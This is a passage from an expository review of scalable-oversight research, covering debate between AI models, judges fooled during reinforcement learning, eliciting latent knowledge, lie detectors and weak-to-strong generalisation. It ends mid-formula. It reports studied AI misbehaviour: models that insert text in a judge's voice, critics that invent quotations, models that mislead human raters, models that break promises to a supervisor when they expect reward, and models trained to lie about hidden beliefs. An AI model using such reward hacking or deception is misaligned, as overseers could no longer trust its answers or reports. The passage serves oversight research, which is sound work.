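In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. For each question, the judge saw one true statement and one false one. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed would tend to choose the wrong statement about American policy towards them. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief of this kind.

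The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had no hidden document to quote from, and each turn was limited to 100 words. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the evidence that people did better than chance after debate is weak. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before debate and 53 after, and guessing between two statements would produce 53 or more correct answers fairly often. In a further analysis that combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debate reached 65.3%.

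Judges were also more often correct when they were confident. In a larger set of judgments made after debates, 61.3% were correct overall, compared with 75.0% of those in which people reported at least 85% confidence. Only about 28% of judgments were that confident, so an overseer that acted on these and referred the rest to an expert would refer most cases and still be wrong on a quarter of those it kept.

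### AI judges on the same questions

The AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested mostly knew more than the people did. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before the debate and 90.4% after it, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy changed by a few points at most for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and fell by about six points for Claude Sonnet 4, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

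The weakest models became less accurate after debates. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the score expected from guessing. The other two small open models also declined, though not significantly. Gemma could answer most of the questions correctly on its own, so missing knowledge can't explain most of its errors after the debate. The arguments seem to have led it to abandon correct answers.

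Human judges started with much lower accuracy than the AI judges and had more room to improve, so it is hard to conclude that people are better at judging debates in general. Carro and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by telling AI judges to hold a mistaken belief about each topic. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. However, a model told to believe something false may behave differently from a person who is actually mistaken.

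A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. With the weakest judge, this format did 6.3% better on average than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges may find it easier to follow an agreed line of reasoning than to choose between two polished arguments. But the method relies on the consultants resolving their disagreement correctly, and a judge who lacks the facts can't tell whether they have.

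### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

Debate can help more when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, but a judge that is too weak may be unable to follow the arguments. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with one as strong as the debaters cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The stronger judge found more of the errors by itself. Gemma 7B in 2024 and Gemma-3-4B in 2026 were too weak to benefit from debate, which sometimes made their judgments worse.

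Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this relationship with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If a judge has rating $E_G$ and a debater arguing for the wrong answer has rating $E_H$, the judge succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A judge rated 400 points lower than the debater would therefore succeed 9% of the time. These ratings measure skill at the debate game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using scores from a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots, then measured how skill in each role rose with those scores.

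On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating judges as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected this because debaters work against each other. The pattern was similar on questions about hidden stories and on logic problems, but on BoolQ, more capable models were hardly better judges. Where the pattern holds, stronger debaters do not defeat a judge more often, but a weak judge still does badly.

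Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If two steps each succeed 72% of the time, both succeed only 52% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that the best chain of debates would succeed 51.7% of the time, and that the rate would fall further for stronger systems.

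Debate did much better than the other three games Engels and colleagues studied, which had success rates of 9% to 14%. In one of those games, the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in a program. But the comparison probably makes debate look better than it is. A judge who picks one of two answers at random would succeed half the time, so debate's success rate of 51.7% is little reassurance. The estimate also relies on trends fitted to existing models and assumes that the debaters keep opposing each other, though the researchers acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

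### Missing pages and missing expertise

Hidden-text experiments are a good model of some real oversight problems. An overseer who has not read a long contract, a patient's records or the log of an AI agent's actions is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. A debater can quote the hidden text, and the judge can confirm that the quotation is genuine. The judge can also usually understand the text. In Kenton and colleagues' study, for example, judges did best when they had the article.

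Missing expertise is often harder to supply. Suppose two models disagree about whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. The judge can see the shadow as well as the models can, but doesn't know what a tumour looks like. One model could quote a textbook, and the other could reply that the description applies only to a different kind of scan. To settle that, the judge would need more of the expertise it lacks.

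In experiments on code and puzzles, judges have every fact they need and lack only skill. A counterexample gives them something small to check, as a quotation does when the debate is about a story the judge can't read. The large gains that Elasky and colleagues found are therefore evidence about errors in reasoning, not evidence that debate can correct a judge who lacks a fact and has nowhere to look it up.

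The results from Kenton and colleagues fit this distinction, since debate helped most clearly when debaters could quote an article, but the tasks with and without an article also differed in subject and difficulty. The experiment by Carro and colleagues had modest results, which are a reason for caution because it comes closest to debate about facts that judges can't check. Its human judges knew little about the topics, and the debaters had no shared document.

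All of these experiments may overstate how well judges would do against a model determined to deceive them. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had trained the debater models to be honest, which may have weakened the arguments for wrong answers. In the blockade debate, the dishonest model conceded the facts that counted most against it.

A stricter test could reuse the invented worlds and tell the dishonest debater to make up facts whenever that would help it win. Researchers could then compare judges who can't look anything up, judges who choose what to look up, and judges who look up the one claim that the debaters agree decides the answer. If accuracy fell to about 50% without a source and recovered when judges could check the disputed claim, then debate would be a good way to identify the fact a judge is missing, but the judge would still have to look it up.

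## Training strong models against less knowledgeable judges

In the debate experiments, nobody updated the models after a verdict, so a judge's mistake affected only that verdict. Developers also use verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn to give false answers that the judge accepts. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the developers wanted.

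### How training amplifies a judge's ignorance

Suppose a strong model answers the question about the obscure chemist's birthday many times. It gives the true date in 40% of its attempts and a wrong date in 50%. In the other 10%, it gives a wrong date and falsely claims that a parish register confirms it. The judge, who knows nothing about the chemist, accepts 60% of the answers that give only a date, whether right or wrong, and 90% of the answers that mention a register.

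In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | True date | Wrong date | Wrong date with invented register | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 63% |
| 5 | 24% | 30% | 46% | 74% |
| 10 | 6% | 8% | 86% | 86% |

The share of attempts that are wrong answers the judge accepts rises from 39% before training to 82% after ten rounds, even though the judge treats each kind of answer exactly as it did at the start. A developer who saw only the last column would think the model had improved.

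The ratio of true to wrong plain dates stays at 4 to 5 throughout. The judge doesn't know which are true and accepts both equally often, so training favors neither. The damage occurs because the judge mistakes an answer's register for evidence.

Training can only amplify something the model already does at least occasionally. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures this with a quantity called exposure, the average number of rewards that a faulty pattern earns in each training step:

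$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ the share that show the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of those that the judge accepts. With 512 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns about nine rewards per step. If it appears in one answer in 100,000, it earns one reward every 217 steps or so. A judge's worst weakness may therefore do little harm if the model rarely stumbles on it.

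### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when the judges are people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from a model that imitated human ratings. For the programs, the models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

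People then evaluated answers from before and after training. They had three minutes per story question and ten per program.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
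| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators found the trained models' invented evidence more convincing. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the programs had also become harder to read.

Later work cast doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward model never received the story. The model in training received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases was not enough to answer the question. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason first, training on general ratings raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming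 experiment.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend hiding the story from the reward model as a way to simulate people who have no time to check long references. On that reading, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training but fairly direct evidence about judges who lack the facts. Still, missing information was probably not the only cause. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy hardly rose above chance but did not fall as the reward increased.

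### AI judges in mathematics

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using AI judges that saw no reference answers. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy did not change. Better judges were fooled less, but even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

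That judge had all the numbers it needed, so its error was reasoning-bound. Simply requiring a judge to commit to its own answer first may prevent many such errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a judge that had accepted a trained model's errors rejected almost all of them under this requirement. The judge must be able to work out the answer, however, and Krumdick and colleagues found no such benefit on questions that the judge could not answer.

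### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that judges judged debates more accurately after the debaters had trained. But the experimenters assigned which side each debater argued, so the result does not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

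*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this directly in August 2026 using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

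In the single-player baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes that accepted the final answer. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

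In the debate version, a critic with the same weights as the proposer read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was $1-r$, where $r$ was the proposer's reward. Accuracy now stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer.

To compare methods, the DeepMind team calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method makes up:

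$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{p_{\text{debate}} - p_{\text{baseline}}}{p_{\text{ceiling}} - p_{\text{baseline}}} = \frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

Here $p$ is peak accuracy in per cent on problems held back from training. The ceiling is the accuracy the model reaches when it is rewarded according to the true answers. A method has a PGR of 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 1 if it matches the ceiling. Researchers use the same measure for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

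The 45% of the gap that debate recovered is a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. The 45% estimate is also imprecise, because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap.

In another respect, the figure understates the benefit. It compares each method at the point in training where its accuracy peaks, and a developer can find that point only by checking against known answers. Without those answers, the developer might train the baseline well past its peak, whereas the choice of when to stop matters less with debate.

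The team then handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The baseline failed sooner, and a single critique protected the judge less than before. When the proposer could answer the critic, accuracy recovered almost to the level that one critique had achieved with the normal judge. A stronger model's arguments can therefore partly replace a judge's own reasoning, at least when the problem contains everything the judge needs.

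### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic that earns reward by getting solutions rejected can also learn to mislead the judge. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post. The successful runs limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

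The critic became dishonest despite its instructions. The standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, which the critic often did early in training but rarely did by the end. With the handicapped judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

The team is willing to accept some dishonesty from the critic because it plans to deploy only the proposer's first answer. The judge's rewards therefore only need to favour correct solutions, which they can do even when the judge has become far too harsh. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the proposer still earns more reward on average for correct solutions.

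This may explain the results of Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B debaters on hard problems from a mathematics benchmark, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than consultancy did, but less than training on the true answers. In the longer debates, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

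The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also began to reject correct solutions more often, but the change was slower. The accuracy results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They present the results as an early sign of promise and do not claim that either method is better.

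It is unsettled whether the critic needs training. The DeepMind team found that an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that optimising both the proposer and the critic was not measurably better than optimising the proposer against a fixed critic. They imitated training by sampling many responses and keeping the ones the judge preferred. This method cannot produce tactics that are very rare in the original model, so it could miss benefits and tricks that emerge over a long training run.

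### Models that learn to please the grader

Besides a set of tricks, a model could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and providing it. If the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader.

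Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

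The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader thus changed the rate by 78 percentage points late in the run and 16 early on.

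The late versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. The increase was clear on average across 14 sets of tasks, but small or uncertain on some of them. Training that specifically rewarded cheating had a larger effect. In one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

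A model that aims to please its judge could be a serious problem when the judge lacks facts. Suppose the model knows that a regulator has lowered a dose cap and that the judge still believes the old one. It would recommend a dose based on the old cap. Højmark and colleagues did not test cases where the grader was mistaken about a fact. The model would also need a good idea of what its judge believes, but judges are often language models themselves, and a stronger model may be able to predict the gaps in their knowledge.

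### What mathematics leaves untested

Wells and colleagues and the DeepMind team both studied debate training in mathematics, where researchers can measure accuracy exactly and a judge can redo any step that a critic disputes. A judge can't check the chemist's birthday that way, and a critic rewarded for rejections would object to every date. The mathematics results don't show whether debate training would still favour true answers in that situation.

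The DeepMind team plans to move on to "fuzzy" tasks that have no clear right answer, such as open-ended research and judging writing quality. That would not fill this gap, because factual questions have right answers. Researchers could mark responses to them as easily as solutions to mathematics problems, while keeping the facts from the judge.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models on factual questions without debate. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered from memory or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for declining to answer.

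When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model memorised it for that question, but the error hardly affected new questions. Training on the true answers did not help much on new questions either. It corrected less than one more answer per hundred than training on the majority vote of the model's own earlier answers, with no outside grader. A judge's ignorance of individual facts may therefore do less harm beyond the training questions than one would expect from the birthday example.

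However, the models did pick up a judge's doubts about a whole category. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B declined to name 98% of the former capitals that it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It could still name 94% of the capitals it had declined to name when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". Overall accuracy and the overall rate of declining did not reveal the loss. Combining five judges by majority vote did not prevent it, because the judges shared these doubts.

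The models in this study were no stronger than most of their judges and gave short answers without arguments, so they had little chance to learn to persuade. But the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In the birthday example, a model might give the false date only when asked that one question but cite invented registers in answering many others.

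## Eliciting what the evaluated model itself knows

A model that has learned to give answers its judge approves of may recommend a dose based on the old cap even when it has the current one stored. Elicitation is meant to bring such knowledge out. If it worked perfectly, the overseer would not need to know any fact the model had stored.

### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI system that protects a diamond by controlling the equipment in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they like.

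Many of these action plans are too complicated for people to follow. Suppose one of them lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted footage shows a diamond, so people approve the plan. Watching more closely wouldn't help, because the footage doesn't show that the diamond is gone. But the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

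The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases people can't judge.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage.

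| Case | Person's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | "There" | "There" | "There" |
| Diamond visibly stolen | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Diamond stolen, tampering undetectable | "There" | "Gone" | "There" |

People can label the first two kinds of case correctly, and both reporters answer them correctly. The reporters differ only in the third kind, where people would give the wrong label. Adding such cases to the training data would make the problem worse by favoring the human simulator, because only the human simulator would match the wrong labels.

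An overseer who lacks the fact can't tell the reporters apart by checking their answers. When the direct translator correctly says that the diamond is gone, its answer looks wrong to the overseer. Giving people an hour for each label instead of a minute would let them label more cases correctly, but the reporter could then learn to predict what people believe after an hour.

Christiano and colleagues worry that training could produce the human simulator, because the training score doesn't rule it out. They don't claim that it will, but they want a method that would work even in the worst case. The direct translator's job is also harder than its name suggests, because it has to connect the predictor's representation to human concepts. The predictor might store what is at every position in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

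*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about training on feedback. It defines an "evaluation simulator" as a model that reports its evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under that feedback is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favor one equally capable model over another may produce either an evaluation simulator or an honest model.

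The theorems assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the translation problem. They also apply only to training that depends on a model's behaviour. A method that examines the model's internals might be able to favour the honest model.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best-known early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. It uses a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Training a probe normally requires correct labels, but CCS needs only questions.

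It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The model processes both, and the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the final word alone. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$, and training minimises the average over all questions of

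$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 1 and 0, the loss is zero.

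But the loss is also zero if the probe gives the true statement 0 and the false one 1, so CCS can separate the statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by reporting whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the answers.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for a bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In the most relevant test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. The model's activations therefore still contained information that its answers no longer reflected.

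### Consistent answers that aren't the truth

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the question, such as whether it begins with the letter A. It only has to give 1 to the answer "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

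One experiment tested whether CCS could classify film reviews as positive or negative when the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of its probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, and the probes learned to predict that opinion.

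This is close to the vault problem, because an overseer's beliefs are usually consistent too. A person who thinks the diamond is there also thinks that "the diamond is gone" is false, so a probe for the person's beliefs would have a low loss. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, but the next most prominent difference may not be whether they are true.

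### Models that give Bob false answers

To test probes properly, researchers need a model that gives false answers while still representing the true ones internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained such models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make rule-based errors when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for instance, a model given a prompt with Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as in 28 + 35 = 73.

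Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates an overseer who can label only easy cases and wants to know the truth about hard ones. They measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that copied the model's answers to Bob would score 0.53, and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, which closes 75% of the gap between those two scores.

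That probe learned from correct labels. CCS closed 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, and 15% when trained on all the questions. CCS is attractive mainly because it can learn from questions nobody can label, but here adding those questions made it worse.

An overseer may not need the true answer if it can detect that something is wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* recasts the vault problem as separating cases where the model predicts footage of a diamond for the usual reason, that the diamond is there, from cases where it predicts the same footage because of tampering. Mallen and colleagues built detectors that recorded what was normal for Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. The best detector scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. It did less well on the three kinds of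 question where the models' answers differed little between the two names, so it probably responded to more than the name.

These results are encouraging, but they come from models with at most 12 billion parameters that had just learned the correct answers for Alice. Each probe was also trained and tested on the same kind of question.

### Facts that a model never generates

More recent work has looked for facts that models learned in ordinary training. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters express with what a probe can find inside them. They asked about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

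"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, two correct phrasings and 50 wrong answers make 100 pairs, and ranking 90 of them correctly means the measured knowledge is 0.9. Answers can be scored using the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or using a probe on its activations. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe than with any output-based score in all three models, by 40% on average. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

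For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer although the model had never produced it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's single best answer. Accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the sample had always included the correct answer.

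Thinking can help models recall some facts they otherwise can't, but these models answered without it. The result suggests that when two sources disagree about who published a record, an overseer might use a probe to see which name a strong model rates as more plausible, even if the model would never have generated either. As with recognition in general, it is hard to tell how much of this comes from memory of the fact and how much from association. The probe also needed about 2,000 questions of the same four types with known answers.

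The gap between what a model encodes and what it says may be smaller in stronger models. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared probes with ordinary prompting on analogies. On one task, probes on open models' activations did better than prompting those models, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus matched the probes when prompted. On a harder task about analogies between stories, probing the open models gave no advantage over prompting them. These results concern models that fail to use what they have encoded, and a capable model could still withhold what it knows.

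### Models with hidden beliefs

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to elicit this knowledge was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model finish it. An opening such as "The user's gender is" makes it hard for the model to continue with a denial. This method doesn't require access to activations, but the auditor needs some idea of what to ask about.

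*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough recent test of probes. Cooney and colleagues argue that many earlier tests are hard to interpret because nobody had established that the models were lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex. They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and checked that the reasoning stated the hidden belief.

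In one example, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery. The model reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user then asks whether the model believes they are male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing and tells the user it doesn't know.

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors: a model that reads the evaluated model's reasoning, a detector that uses the probabilities of the evaluated model's answers to follow-up questions, and two probes. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, two of these three fell to 0.50 and 0.52. The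 third, a new probe trained on transcripts that include a follow-up question about lying, scored 0.65.

A score of 0.65 is too low for most uses. Suppose one answer in 20 is a lie, and the detector catches 65% of lies and passes 65% of honest answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 32 of the 50 lies along with about 332 honest answers, so only about one in 11 flagged answers would be a lie.

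The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that testing a lie detector is circular. Someone must already know what the model believes, so tests can include only lies that some method can detect.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected an influential earlier result. A probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After they fixed an error in how its threshold was set, it caught 73.2%. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still be useful alongside other auditing tools. Encouragingly, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted.

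Mallen and colleagues may have got better results because their probes only had to generalise within one kind of question and one model, whereas Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies that a model learned in training.

### Rewarding honesty

Honesty training is meant to make a model report its beliefs without anyone reading its activations. Developers can't observe those beliefs directly, so they usually have to reward correct answers and hope the model becomes honest. Friedl and colleagues show that for a sufficiently capable and well-informed model, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. The problem is how the model behaves in cases that developers can't grade.

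Developers could instead reward a model whenever a lie detector classifies its answer as honest. The model might then become honest, or it might learn to lie in ways that the detector misses. Cooney and colleagues did not train models against their detectors, but they call doing so an important next step. Two of the four detectors already performed at or near chance on models that had not been trained against them, so such a reward would be risky to train on.

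Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can also backfire. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a model trained with a strict judge learned to deny knowledge it had.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation takes the opposite approach to probing. It accepts that the overseer's labels contain errors and asks whether a strong model trained on them will copy the errors or do better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models standing in for human overseers:

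1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples.
2. They trained a strong model on those imperfect labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

The hope is that the weak supervisor's labels need only show the strong model which task to do, since it already has most of the ability. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own ceiling on language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to ordinary oversight.

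This is consistent with the theorem that learnable mistakes always produce an evaluation simulator, because the theorem describes a model that fits its feedback as well as possible, and GPT-4 did not fit the weak labels that closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. It attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns that too much training makes the strong model overfit the weak labels.

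Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem could be harder. Strong models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they may imitate a human overseer's mistakes more easily than a small model's. The training data also included examples of people performing these same tasks well, so the ability may have been unusually easy to elicit. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to elicit.

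### Labels that the model finds for itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without the overseer's labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels $D$ that scores highly on

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D).$$

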